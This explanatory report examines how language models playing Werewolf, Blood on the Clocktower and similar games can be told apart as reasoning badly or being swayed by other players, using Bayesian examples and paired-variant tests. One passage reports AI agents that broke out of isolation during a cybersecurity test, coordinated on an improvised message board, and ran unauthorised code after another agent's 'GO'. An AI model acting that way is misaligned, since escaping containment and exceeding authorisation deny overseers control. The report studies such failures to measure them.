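# Telling poor reasoning from being swayed by talk when language models play deception games

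## The games, and why a wrong vote does not explain itself

In a social deduction game, players have hidden roles, and an informed minority lies while an uninformed majority tries to identify the liars by talking and voting. Examples include Werewolf (also called Mafia), Avalon, Among Us and Blood on the Clocktower. This report calls the majority the village side and the minority the wolf side in every game. Researchers and hobbyists now have large language models play these games, mostly against each other, to measure abilities that math and coding tests don't, such as lying and catching liars.

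When the village side votes out one of its own, the record of the game shows that the voters were wrong, but not why. They may have reasoned badly from what they knew, or another player may have talked them into something the facts did not support. These faults need different fixes, because more practice at deduction would do little for a model that is easily swayed by confident speakers.

### A bluff built on a true report

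In Blood on the Clocktower, every player has a character with a special power. The evil players know each other from the start. One of them is the Demon, who secretly kills a player each night, and the others are its minions. Each day, all the players vote on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins by killing off the good players first.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, describes a game in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the evil team and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 played the good team. The Demon, named Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns that one of two players holds a certain minion role, as in a match from a separate benchmark recorded in Clocktower Radio's *Game Detail*. One of Harper's minions, Alex, was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after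 the Baron dies. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse Alex: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." The Undertaker is a good character who learns the role of an executed player.

Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed Alex. The real Undertaker then truthfully announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that "Harper's ping was real", meaning that the accusation had come from a genuine power. Harper became the most trusted player and kept killing until evil won.

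Alex was evil and the Undertaker was honest, as the Opus 5.5 players believed. Their mistake was to infer that Harper was the Investigator because Harper's accusation was correct. Evil players know who their teammates are, so they can make a correct accusation whenever they are willing to sacrifice one.

How bad that step was depends on how often Demons sacrifice a minion to gain trust. A real Investigator holds two names, so the first of the two to die is the minion about half the time. A Demon who stages a sacrifice always hits one. Suppose that false Investigators stage a sacrifice in a tenth of their games and never hit a minion otherwise. Then the Undertaker's report multiplies the odds that Harper is honest by five (0.5 divided by 0.1), and trusting Harper more is sound reasoning that a clever opponent exploited. If they stage one in half of their games, the report should leave the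 odds unchanged.

The good players may have overlooked the possibility of a sacrifice, or considered it and guessed that it was rare. Trust in Harper may also have grown through the talk itself, as each player heard the others vouch for Harper, who had been credited with the first execution. The good players were all copies of the same model, so if one had a blind spot, the others probably had it too and would not have outvoted the mistaken player.

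Another of Patel's games raises the same difficulty, this time over a rule. Opus 5.5 played evil against the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the good players had correctly accused the Demon. One of the good players was the Saint, whose execution makes the good team lose immediately. A minion with the power to replace a dead Demon joined the accusers and proposed a test: if the game went on after this execution, the Saint must be lying and should die next. The Saint agreed. The test is worthless, because the game would also go on if a minion had taken the Demon's place. A player who accepts it may have forgotten that such a minion can exist, or may know this but disregard it because the person proposing the test is loudly calling for the Demon's death.

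### How a game of Werewolf runs

Werewolf is simpler, and most of the experiments on language models use it or a close variant. A seven-player game works as follows.

1. The moderator secretly deals the roles: two wolves, a seer, a protector (often called the doctor) and three villagers with no power. The wolves learn each other's identity. Everyone else learns only their own role.
2. At night the wolves agree on a victim. The seer picks one player and learns whether that player is a wolf. The protector picks one player to guard, and if the wolves chose the same one, nobody dies.
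3. In the morning the moderator announces who died, if anyone, but not who did what.
4. The survivors discuss. Anyone may claim any role, truthfully or not.
5. They vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. In many versions that player's role becomes public.
6. Nights and days alternate until the village side has voted out both wolves, or until the wolves equal the other players in number and win.

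The village side has very little room for error. If the protector never guesses right, six players remain on the first day, two of them wolves. A wrong vote then leaves two wolves against three others, the next night's kill makes it two against two, and the village loses. But a villager who votes at random on that first day has a 40% chance of picking a wolf, since two of the five possible targets are wolves. A single vote, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of how well the villager reasoned.

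The rules of these games vary. *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a six-player tournament run by the French start-up Foaster. Its only protector was a Witch, who had one potion to save the wolves' victim and another to kill, and an elected mayor broke tied votes. *God I Love AIslop* (sylvia, 2026) recounts a Mafia game in which the doctor may not save the same player two nights in a row. A model that applies a rule from the wrong version can reach a false conclusion even if its reasoning is sound.

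In Avalon, players propose and vote on teams for a series of missions. Evil players on a team can sabotage its mission, and no one is eliminated. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hint at it discreetly, because if the evil side loses the missions, it still wins if its Assassin can name Merlin.

In Among Us, most players are crew members who carry out tasks around a spaceship while one or more impostors kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players compare what they saw, including who was in which room, and vote on whom to eject.

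### How a language model takes part

A language model plays deception games through text alone. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a single prompt holds the rules, the player's private knowledge and the public history of the game so far, and the model replies in ordinary language. Depending on the phase, an evaluator's program prompts the model for a speech, a vote or a rating of how suspicious each other player seems. The program adds public replies to the transcript and passes it to the next player.

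A wolf in such a game can persuade only through wording, reputation and the pressure of many players agreeing, since it has no face or tone of voice. But the model reads the wolf's words in the same stream of text as the rules and its own secret role. An opponent's plea such as "Vote out player 4 now" is phrased like an instruction, so the model has to keep track of which sentences in the prompt it should obey.

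The prompt's design also affects how well a model plays. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* reports that performance "improved significantly across the board" after Clocktower Radio changed its set-up to draw out the players' deductive reasoning, much as a human player might think out loud. A score therefore reflects both the model and the set-up, and some failures that look like the model's own may come from how the organiser presented the game.

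Many organisers keep more than the public transcript. Foaster paired every speech with the player's private thoughts and could record voting intentions before and after each message. These records help, but the reason a model writes down may not be what caused its vote.

### What a win rate leaves out

Most published comparisons report who won. Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games of Clocktower, in each of which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, the first flagship model of the year, from February. Elo is the rating system of competitive chess. It turns a rating gap *d* into an expected share of wins:

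expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With *d* = 430, this gives 0.92, which is Patel's figure of about 92% wins for Astra over Opus 4.6, so *d* and the win rate express the same result.

The gap is large for seven months, and Patel reads it as progress in long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning. That may well be right, but other explanations would produce the same gap. Opus 4.6 could deduce as well as Astra but believe liars more readily. It might identify the liars but fail to persuade its teammates, or match Astra on the good team but lie badly on the evil one.

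Splitting the results by team removes some of this ambiguity, because models with similar overall ratings can differ in how well they play each side. On the Clocktower Radio leaderboard, where each pair of models plays every set-up twice with the teams swapped, Kimi K2.6 is rated 1747 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro 1743. Kimi wins 76% of its games on the good team and 74% on the evil team, while MiMo wins 88% and 58%. This difference could be partly luck, since Kimi has played 34 matches and MiMo 26.

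*El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of Patel's benchmark on a Spanish-language web-hosting blog, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lie about equally well. It attributes OpenAI's lead to play on the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence. This does not show that they reason better, because a player who distrusts a single clue may be weighing evidence better or may simply be harder to persuade.

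Foaster also rates each model twice, once as wolf and once as villager. Grok-4 scored 1134 as a wolf and 1312 as a villager. Foaster describes the villager rating as a measure of resistance to manipulation, which claims too much, because a villager also loses points by misunderstanding the rules.

In two games from that tournament, the real Seer told the truth on the first day and the village side voted the Seer out. In one, a villager played by Kimi-K2 insisted that no real Seer would reveal the role so early, took a slip in the Seer's wording as proof of a lie, and persuaded the others. The wolves hardly had to act. In the other, the Seer had correctly named the mayor as a wolf. The mayor, played by grok-4-fast-reasoning, did not dispute the finding but complained that such a rushed accusation would divide the village, and the village voted the Seer out as a troublemaker. Foaster blames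 a rigid false premise in the first game and social engineering in the second, a distinction that a table of wins and losses would not show. Both readings are plausible, but the Kimi-K2 villager was also reacting to how the Seer spoke, and the voters in the second game may have shared that villager's doubts about early claims.

A final result can also hide good play. *The Perfect Bluff* (Yui, 2026) describes a Werewolf game in which the Seer found a wolf on the first night and the Doctor blocked three of the first four kills. By the fourth day the village had voted out one wolf and cornered the last, with three villagers left. Then that wolf, played by Gemini 3 Pro, posed as the Doctor and won. The statistics count the game as a village loss, just as they would if the village had played badly from the start.

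A game's result also cannot be credited to any one player. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Survival* that strong teammates can win the game for a player who decides badly, and that a wolf can survive by repeating what the villagers say while contributing almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues ran into the same limit when they trained a model by rewarding it only for winning. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 and then fell to about 0.38 by the end of training. In Avalon, it averaged only about 0.25. When they instead rewarded models for correctly naming the hidden teams from a transcript, the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon. Reward and accuracy measure different things, so these numbers are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues explain that a win or a loss mixes together reading roles, talking,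 coordinating votes and the other players' responses, which is as much a problem for evaluation as for training.

### The Witch who believed a wolf

If results are too coarse, we can look closely at a single mistake instead, as Song and colleagues do with one from Foaster's games. The Witch used her potion at night to save a villager. The next day a wolf falsely claimed to have been the player attacked, and the Witch believed it.

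The claim is useful to a wolf because wolves do not attack their own, so the supposed victim looks innocent. But it should fail with the Witch. The wolves choose a single target each night, only they and the Witch know who it was, and this Witch had saved that target herself.

Several explanations fit:

- She did not apply the rule that there is only one target a night, and supposed that the wolves could have attacked two players.
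- The night's events were somewhere in her prompt, but by the time of the discussion she had lost track of them.
- She had both facts available and failed to put them together.
- She saw the contradiction and gave the wolf's account more weight than her own knowledge, because it sounded sincere or because others accepted it.
- She did not believe the wolf at all and played along, since contradicting the claim in public would have exposed her as the Witch.

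Her private reasoning might rule out the last of these. It would help less with the rest, because a model that has lost track of a fact and a model that has set it aside can write the same sentence: "Player 3 was attacked, so player 3 is probably innocent."

The Witch's mistake could come from misunderstanding the rules or from being deceived, and the paper itself describes it both ways. The caption to its illustration presents the case as a failure to grasp the rules fully, while the main text says the Witch fell for a deception. Song and colleagues suspect that, in general, models both misread the rules of the version in play and take other players' persuasive statements for instructions, so that they get "talked into" bad choices.

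## What counts as reasoning badly and what counts as being swayed

To tell whether the Witch misunderstood the game or fell for a lie, we need to know how much the wolf's claim should have changed her beliefs. A listener who changes its mind after someone speaks may be giving in or responding sensibly to new information. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) say in *BASIL* that telling these apart is a central difficulty in studying models that agree too readily.

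The usual word for that tendency, "sycophancy", doesn't help much here. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers use it for agreeing with a false claim, praising excessively and withholding criticism. A villager who believes a wolf's claims is doing something different, so reasoning badly and being swayed need their own definitions.

### The ideal listener

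An ideal listener knows the rules, remembers every public event and everything it learned in private, and has a fair idea of how players in each role behave. When a message arrives, it updates by Bayes' rule. For the question of whether a player is a wolf, the rule is:

odds after the message = odds before × (chance of the message if the player is a wolf ÷ chance of the message if the player is a villager)

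A message that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds where they were, however eloquent it is.

The ideal listener can still be wrong, since a clever opponent can exploit sound reasoning, as the false Investigator may have done. A false belief alone therefore does not show that a listener reasoned badly or was swayed.

A *reasoning failure* is a wrong conclusion about roles or actions that persists when the listener gets the same information in plain form. *Being swayed* means changing a belief or vote in response to a message more than its content and source justify. *Content* is the message's claims, recommendations and reasons, including how certain the speaker claims to be. *Wording* is everything else about how the speaker puts it, such as urgency, polish or repetition. *Source* means the speaker's role, knowledge and record, as far as the listener can judge them.

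A listener can also be swayed against the speaker. The Kimi-K2 villager who took a slip in the real Seer's wording as proof of a lie changed its belief a lot on very little evidence.

### One accusation among seven players

In an example game of Werewolf, two of the seven players are wolves. The observer is a villager and knows nothing about the six others, so each of them is a wolf with probability 2/6, or about 0.33. Player A then accuses player B.

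Suppose each player accuses exactly one other player. A villager accuses each wolf with probability 0.30 and each other villager with probability 0.10, since villagers have some skill at spotting wolves. A wolf accuses its partner with probability 0.05 and each villager with probability 0.19. These rates are invented, but each player's probabilities add up to 1.

| A | B | Chance before | Chance that A accuses B | Product | Chance after |
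|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | wolf | 0.067 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| wolf | villager | 0.267 | 0.19 | 0.051 | 0.29 |
| villager | wolf | 0.267 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.46 |
| villager | villager | 0.400 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.23 |

The last column is each product divided by 0.174, the sum of all four products. The two rows in which B is a wolf add up to 0.48, so suspicion of B should rise from 0.33 to 0.48. The two in which A is a wolf add up to 0.31, so suspicion of A should fall slightly.

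B looks worse after A's accusation because villagers accuse wolves three times as often as they accuse each other. A looks better because A accused B rather than the observer, who would have known the accusation was false. Wolves accuse the observer 19% of the time and villagers only 10%, so accusing someone else is weak evidence of innocence. Had A accused the observer, suspicion of A should have risen to 0.49.

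An ideal listener would therefore also grow more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser, so these shifts alone do not show that an observer is gullible. This matters for experiments such as the one in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found both shifts in language models on average and interpreted them as signs of credulity.

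How A's accusation should change the observer's suspicion of B depends on what the observer knows about A. If A is certainly a villager, the probability that B is a wolf starts at 0.40, because two of the five remaining players are wolves, and the accusation raises it to 0.67. If A is certainly a wolf, the probability starts at 0.20 and falls to 0.06, because wolves seldom accuse their partners. An observer who knows A is a wolf should therefore become less suspicious of B after the accusation, not more.

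How much an accusation should change suspicion also depends on how good villagers are at spotting wolves. If villagers accused at random, with a 1/6 chance of naming each player, and the wolves behaved as before, A's accusation should *lower* suspicion of B from 0.33 to 0.29. Anyone who says that a model moved too far should therefore state how often they assume accusers are right.

### What an opponent's word is worth

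Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from someone who may want to mislead them. They call a message cheap talk when the speaker can lie without a direct penalty and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with verifiable disclosure, in which speakers may withhold information but cannot lie. Most speech in Werewolf is cheap talk, but players can check claims about votes and deaths because the record of them is public.

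Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. The receiver learns more when the two want similar things.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, analyzes a case where the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver's guess to be too high by some amount *b*. If the sender distinguishes two ranges, the boundary must be at 1/2 − 2*b*. With *b* = 0.1, the sender can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" and nothing finer. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message is credible. When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, as a wolf's and a villager's are, the receiver does no better than if the sender had babbled.

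Four of the six other players share a villager's goal and two want it to fail, but the villager does not know which are which. A wolf's accusation is persuasive only because a villager could have made it, so wolves do best to sound like villagers who see the game differently. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) analyse a game of this sort, in which the receivers do not know whether the sender wishes them well. A hostile sender can choose messages that a friendly one might send if the facts were different. Even after infinitely many messages, receivers who update by Bayes' rule can still disagree about the truth. Staying fooled to the end therefore does not prove that a village reasons badly or is easily swayed.

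According to the theory, the inference that lowers B from 0.20 to 0.06 works only while exposed wolves keep sparing their partners. A wolf that foresaw this inference would accuse all six others equally often, and its accusation would then leave B at 0.20. So there is no fixed correct response to a known liar. An evaluator has to estimate the accusation rates from how the players behave, and those rates may change as models get better at the game.

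### Misread rules, lost events and mistaken motives

There are three kinds of reasoning failure. The simplest is misreading the rules. For example, a listener might misapply the rule against protecting the same player two nights in a row and conclude that a truthful doctor is lying.

A listener may also know the rules but lose track of events. For example, it may hear an accusation that B has been shielding a wolf and forget that B voted to eject that wolf on the first day. The speaker doesn't need to be persuasive for this to happen, since the listener would make the same mistake if the accusation were written in a plain note.

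The third kind is a wrong inference about motives. The listener has the rules and the facts right but misjudges what a player in a given role would do. If it thinks wolves never accuse their partners, it will treat anyone a wolf has accused as cleared. Its arithmetic may be correct but use wrong estimates of how often players in each role act a certain way. The players who trusted the false Investigator may have made this kind of mistake.

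### Commands, confidence, sources and majorities

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for the mental abilities that guard people against being misinformed. They contrast vigilance with blind trust but not with trust in general, and a vigilant listener still believes most of what reliable people say. The listener checks both the source of a message (whether the speaker is competent and means well) and its content (whether it fits with what the listener already knows). Being swayed is a lapse in this vigilance, and it takes four forms.

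*Obeying a command.* Sperber and colleagues point out that someone can understand a request without complying with it, and that a person making one usually claims some authority. In a deception game, only the organiser has authority over a model. Another player's "vote for B now" is evidence about what that player wants, and a model that treats it as an order complies without considering whether to agree.

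*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from outside games. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from the internet broke out during a cybersecurity test and coordinated through an improvised message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

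A listener is responding to style or confidence when it changes its view more because a speaker is forceful, fluent or insistent, although the claims and reasons are the same. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested this on seven models answering exam-style questions. A simulated user disagreed with each answer, using statements that human raters had graded for pressure. Greater pressure made only Ministral 14B more likely to give way, and it made two versions of GPT-6 less likely to do so.

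A listener *overtrusts a source* when it gives a speaker more credit than it has grounds for. In the same experiment, five of the seven models gave way more readily when the user cited a textbook they could not consult than when the user simply disagreed. This suggests that borrowed authority sways models more than force does. However, the models were talking with a user, and they may defer more to users than to a rival player.

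A good source is both competent and well-meaning, but few players in these games are both. Wolves know exactly who the other wolves are but do not mean well, while ordinary villagers mean well but know almost nothing. The Seer is one of the few roles that combine good intentions with real knowledge, which is why wolves so often claim to be the Seer. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) divides a speaker's motivation into intentions and incentives. A player's incentives follow from its role, so a listener who has worked out the role knows a good deal about how far to trust what the player says.

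*Yielding to a majority.* A listener yields to a majority when it treats repeated accusations as independent evidence. Agreement among many players can be strong evidence. In the worked example, a second player who independently accuses B should raise suspicion from 0.48 to 0.62, and a third should raise it to 0.74. But if the later speakers only repeat A, and wolves and villagers are equally likely to do so, suspicion should stay at 0.48. The risk is greater when the players are copies of one model, because they tend to miss the same things.

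A listener could avoid all four by never changing its mind, and would then ignore the real Seer as well. Basta and colleagues therefore separate a model's ability to tell good corrections from bad ones from its general readiness to give way. They take *H*, the share of cases in which it gives way to a user who is right, and *F*, the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong, and calculate:

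discrimination *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A model that yields to nearly everyone, giving way to 90% of users who are right and 80% of those who are wrong, has a *d′* of 0.44 and a *c* of −1.06. A model that gives way to 60% and 10% respectively has a *d′* of 1.53 and a *c* of 0.51. It accepts fewer good corrections but is far better at telling them from bad ones. The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 on *d′*, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministral models scored below 0.9.

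The equivalent in a deception game would be to compare a model's response to true accusations with its response to false ones, and a single shift in belief is not enough to measure either response.

### A true fact chosen by a liar

Suppose A, a wolf, truthfully points out that B once cast a vote that helped a wolf survive. The claim can be checked, but it may still mislead the listener.

Suppose B has voted four times, and that half of a villager's votes look bad in this way, compared with 80% of a wolf's. If A had picked one of B's votes at random, a bad one would multiply the odds that B is a wolf by 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5) and raise suspicion from 0.33 to 0.44. But A searched for a bad vote. About 94% of villagers and nearly all wolves would have at least one bad vote among their four, so finding one should multiply the odds by only 1.06 and raise suspicion to 0.35.

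*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) simulates two listeners who both update by Bayes' rule. The credulous one assumes that speakers want to inform. It learns quickly from cooperative speakers, but persuasive ones easily mislead it. The vigilant one allows for bias by considering what else the speaker could have said. It learns more slowly but ends closer to the truth, even with speakers who only want to persuade. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) similarly allows for a speaker's "hidden agenda".

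People have trouble with this as well. In a randomised experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues found that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selective facts (*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, 2025). Checking each of a wolf's statements for truth would therefore be a weak defence.

A listener that moves to 0.44 because of B's bad vote could have failed in either of two ways. If it never considered that a wolf would search B's record for such a vote, it made a wrong inference about motives. A neutral summary of A's speech would not help, because the summary would contain the same hand-picked vote. If the listener already thought that A was probably a wolf looking for something to use against B, and was swayed anyway, it overtrusted a source. In both cases it could have protected itself by looking up B's other three votes.

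A listener can accept some of what a liar says without trusting the liar. Suppose A shows, from the rules and the public record, that C's story is impossible. Sperber and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, note that someone who presents a logical argument wants the audience to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, not because of the speaker's authority. An ideal listener who has checked the premises accepts the conclusion, even if A is a known wolf.

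### Confidence that comes from knowledge

A listener should give more weight to "I checked B last night, and B is a wolf" than to "B seems a bit off", because the first speaker claims to be the Seer, and a real Seer would know whether B is a wolf. Stated certainty is therefore part of a claim's content, so a listener who responds to it may be weighing the claim correctly.

How much weight a confident claim deserves depends on what the speaker risks if it is false. *Truthfully Misleading* describes a trade-off in which speakers who commit more firmly to a claim persuade more easily but suffer more damage to their reputation if caught deceiving. A wolf that claims to be the Seer on the first day risks a challenge from the real Seer and several days of questions. On the last day, the same claim carries almost no risk because the game is about to end. The ideal listener should therefore give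 a confident claim less credit late in the game, unless earlier events support it.

Responses to a confident manner are harder to classify. If forceful players were villagers more often, an ideal listener would use that fact, so it would be a mistake to call its response a failure. Research on lie detection gives reason to doubt that manner is so reliable. Sperber and colleagues report from this research that even trained people find it hard to spot liars by their behaviour. That research concerns faces and gestures, though, and language models may leave different traces in text. The fair test is whether style correlates with role among the players the model actually faces.

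### Voting with the group without believing it

An observer suspects C at 0.50 and B at 0.30. Four of the six other players have announced that they will vote for B. The observer cannot save B, and voting for C might make the observer look like B's partner, so it votes for B without changing its suspicions.

By the definitions above, the model has not been swayed. The announcements were good evidence of how the vote would go, and they justified its choice. If its suspicion of B had jumped to 0.60 because four players said so without giving a new reason, it would have yielded to a majority, and the vote would have looked the same. Song and colleagues make a related point about scoring votes against the players' true roles, which is that a player may vote against its real view to mislead others.

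A model can also be swayed in what it says but not in what it does. Basta and colleagues also tested the same seven models as customer-support agents, which were allowed to change an account only after the system had verified the user. Llama 3.3 70B had abandoned correct answers in at least 96% of conversations in which a user pressed it to. As a support agent, it never changed an account for an unverified user in 960 conversations. A clear written policy may have made refusal easier, and a villager deciding how to vote has no rule that definite to follow.

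### The objection that weighing testimony is reasoning

One could object that this distinction divides a single ability in two. Deciding whether to believe someone requires reasoning about what that person knows and wants, and whether the story fits the facts. Sperber and colleagues themselves treat reasoning as a tool of vigilance that serves mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others offer. If the objection holds, a listener who is swayed has simply done a bad job of evaluating what they heard.

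The mathematics appears to support the objection, because Bayes' rule has no separate term for charm. A listener who follows every confident speaker behaves just as if it believed that wolves rarely sound confident. By choosing suitable rates, we could describe any excessive shift as correct updating from a false assumption about how players talk.

This is right as far as it goes, and a single wrong belief will often fit both descriptions. But the two failures respond to different corrections:

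| Failure | What should correct it |
|---|---|
| Misreading the rules | The relevant rule, placed before the question |
| Losing track of events | A plain list of what happened |
| Wrong inference about motives | Facts about how players in each role behave |
| Obeying a command | The command reported as a player's wish |
| Responding to style or confidence | The same claims in neutral words |
| Overtrusting a source | Judging the claim before learning who made it |
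| Yielding to a majority | The reasons without the head count |

If a model errs because it has forgotten a rule, showing it the rule should help, and making the speech calmer should help little. The reverse should hold if the model errs because the speech sounds urgent.

Robinson and colleagues provide the best support for this reply. They gave six models tasks such as choosing the best offer among online listings that included a scam. Working alone, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. With a malicious adviser who could only send messages, their success rate fell by about 41 percentage points. Yet the models could distinguish good advice from bad. When asked to rate the advised action on a scale from −1 to 1, they gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and benevolent advice an average of 0.54.

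Robinson and colleagues then had each model rate the advised action in a separate prompt that left out the adviser's words, and combined this rating with the choice the model made without advice. Performance under malicious advice recovered by 36 points. This procedure added no information about websites, scams or code, so a lack of knowledge about them cannot explain most of the original loss.

The experiment had only 24 tasks, and an average rating can hide many individual misjudgements. The adviser could also give false reasons, so the results do not show how much of the harm came from wording. The same correction lowered performance by about 17 points when the advice was good, so some of the benefit came from listening less to advice in general.

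Basta and colleagues told models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when re-examined. When users claimed authority, Llama then gave way to wrong users 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted correct users only 38% of the time, down from 99%. Of the three models given this instruction, only Llama became better at telling correct users from wrong ones. A general warning to be sceptical is therefore a poor way to diagnose a model that gets swayed. A useful correction has to reduce unjustified shifts while preserving most of the justified ones.

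Some mistakes can be fixed by either of two corrections. A Witch who is unsure whether wolves can attack twice in a night has more reason to rely on a player who sounds certain. If that player is a wolf, reminding her of the rule might prevent her mistake, and so might wording the wolf's claim less confidently. Her mistake depends on both her uncertainty about the rule and her susceptibility to a confident tone, so it would be wrong to attribute it to only one of them. Because both corrections can remove the same error, an evaluator cannot expect the shares of errors that each removes to add up to 100%.

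The two hardest errors to tell apart are a wrong inference about motives and overtrusting a source, because both lead a listener to believe someone it should doubt. Asking the listener to state its assumptions helps distinguish them. Suppose a model states that wolves seldom accuse their partners and that A is certainly a wolf. If A then accuses B, these assumptions imply that B is more likely to be innocent. If the model becomes more suspicious of B anyway, its beliefs about wolves cannot be the cause. If it states instead that wolves accuse their partners all the time, its increased suspicion follows from that belief, so the belief needs correcting.

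## What a comparison of paired variants can show

If each failure responds to its own correction, an evaluator can apply one correction at a time and see whether the model's answers improve. The evaluator starts with an item, which consists of a moment from a game, a question and its correct answer, and writes two versions of it. These *paired variants* share the same evidence and answer but differ in one chosen feature. If a model does better on one version by more than chance would produce, that feature caused the difference.

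The two most important features here are the *rule reminder*, a short extract from the game's rules placed before the question, and *objective speech rewriting*, which replaces the players' speeches with neutral summaries of what they claimed and did. Song and colleagues tried both on televised games of Werewolf.

### Reading a two-by-two table

Suppose a model answers every item four times, once for each combination of original or rewritten speeches, with or without the reminder. The table gives invented accuracies for four possible patterns.

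| Pattern | No change | Reminder only | Rewrite only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reminder helps | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Only the rewrite helps | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Neither helps | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only both together help | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

If only the reminder helps, the model probably misread the rule or failed to apply it, and the way the players spoke had little to do with its errors.

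If only rewriting the transcript as a summary helps, the model may have been responding to commands or to a confident style. But a summary is also shorter and easier to search, so it could help a model that had lost track of who voted for whom, which is a reasoning failure.

The last pattern appears when a model has two problems and fixing only one doesn't help. For example, a wolf might say, "They attacked me last night too, so stop stalling and vote out player 4." A model that follows the command will still do so after a reminder that the wolves have only one target a night. If the evaluator instead rewrites the command as a report of what the speaker wants, the model considers the claim about the attack but accepts it because it doesn't apply the rule. An evaluator who tested each change only separately would mistake this pattern for "neither helps".

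The effects of the two changes can also overlap. Either change might correct the decision of the Witch who was unsure of the rule and impressed by a confident tone, which would give 50% with neither change and 60% with one or both. Subtracting the reminder's gain with the original speeches from its gain with the rewritten ones measures how the changes combine. The result is 10 points when only both together help, −10 when either is enough, and 0 in the other three patterns.

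When neither change helps, the model may have reasoned badly or been persuaded by the content of the talk, which the rewrite preserves. A faithful summary keeps false role claims, the number of accusers and hand-picked facts such as B's one bad vote. A model that still votes out B may have reasoned badly about that vote or trusted the accuser too much, and a rule reminder addresses neither mistake. To find out which, the evaluator has to change something else, for example by hiding who made the accusation or listing B's other votes.

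### Controls for added text and altered speech

A rule reminder also lengthens the prompt, and extra text alone can change a model's answers. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) reports that showing a model long solutions to unrelated problems lowered its accuracy by about 16 points compared with showing it none. More than half of the wrong answers matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. A rule reminder is far shorter than those solutions, so it should lower accuracy less.

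Irrelevant text can also seem to help. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), background passages improved a model's answers even when they were about the wrong subject, and the experiment could not establish that passages on the right subject helped more.

A reminder might also work by making the model more careful. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used one for this purpose in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, urging models to allow for uncertainty and not to infer unsupported connections. The best control is therefore a reminder of another real rule from the same game, with the same length and format but no bearing on the question, such as how the village breaks a tied vote. The difference in accuracy between the two reminders shows how much the relevant rule contributed.

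Speech rewriting changes several things at once, so it needs a series of versions:

| Version | Example | What differs from the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | "Come on, player 4 is definitely a wolf. Vote 4 now!" | – |
| Paraphrase of equal length | "Look, player 4 is certainly a wolf. Get your votes on 4 now!" | The words chosen |
| Summary that keeps the command | Player 2 is certain that player 4 is a wolf. Vote for player 4 now. | Tone and, in longer speeches, length |
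| Summary without the command | Player 2 is certain that player 4 is a wolf and recommends voting for player 4 now. | The form of a command |

The last version still reports the recommendation because it is part of the content. If accuracy rises only with the last version, the model was probably obeying the command. If it rises with the third version, the cause could be the calmer tone or the shorter text, and testing a neutral version of the same length as the original would help show which.

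The paraphrase is needed as a control because rewording alone can change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Rewording a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is little evidence of sensitivity to gender. In another of their experiments, the share of changed answers on one question rose from 6% when the paraphrase altered 5% of the text to 14% when it altered 60%. A paraphrase should therefore change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with.

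A control replay reruns the unchanged prompt from a moment in a game, so it measures only how much the model varies by chance. Yang, Levy and colleagues found 14 effects larger than this kind of variation, but 12 of them were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

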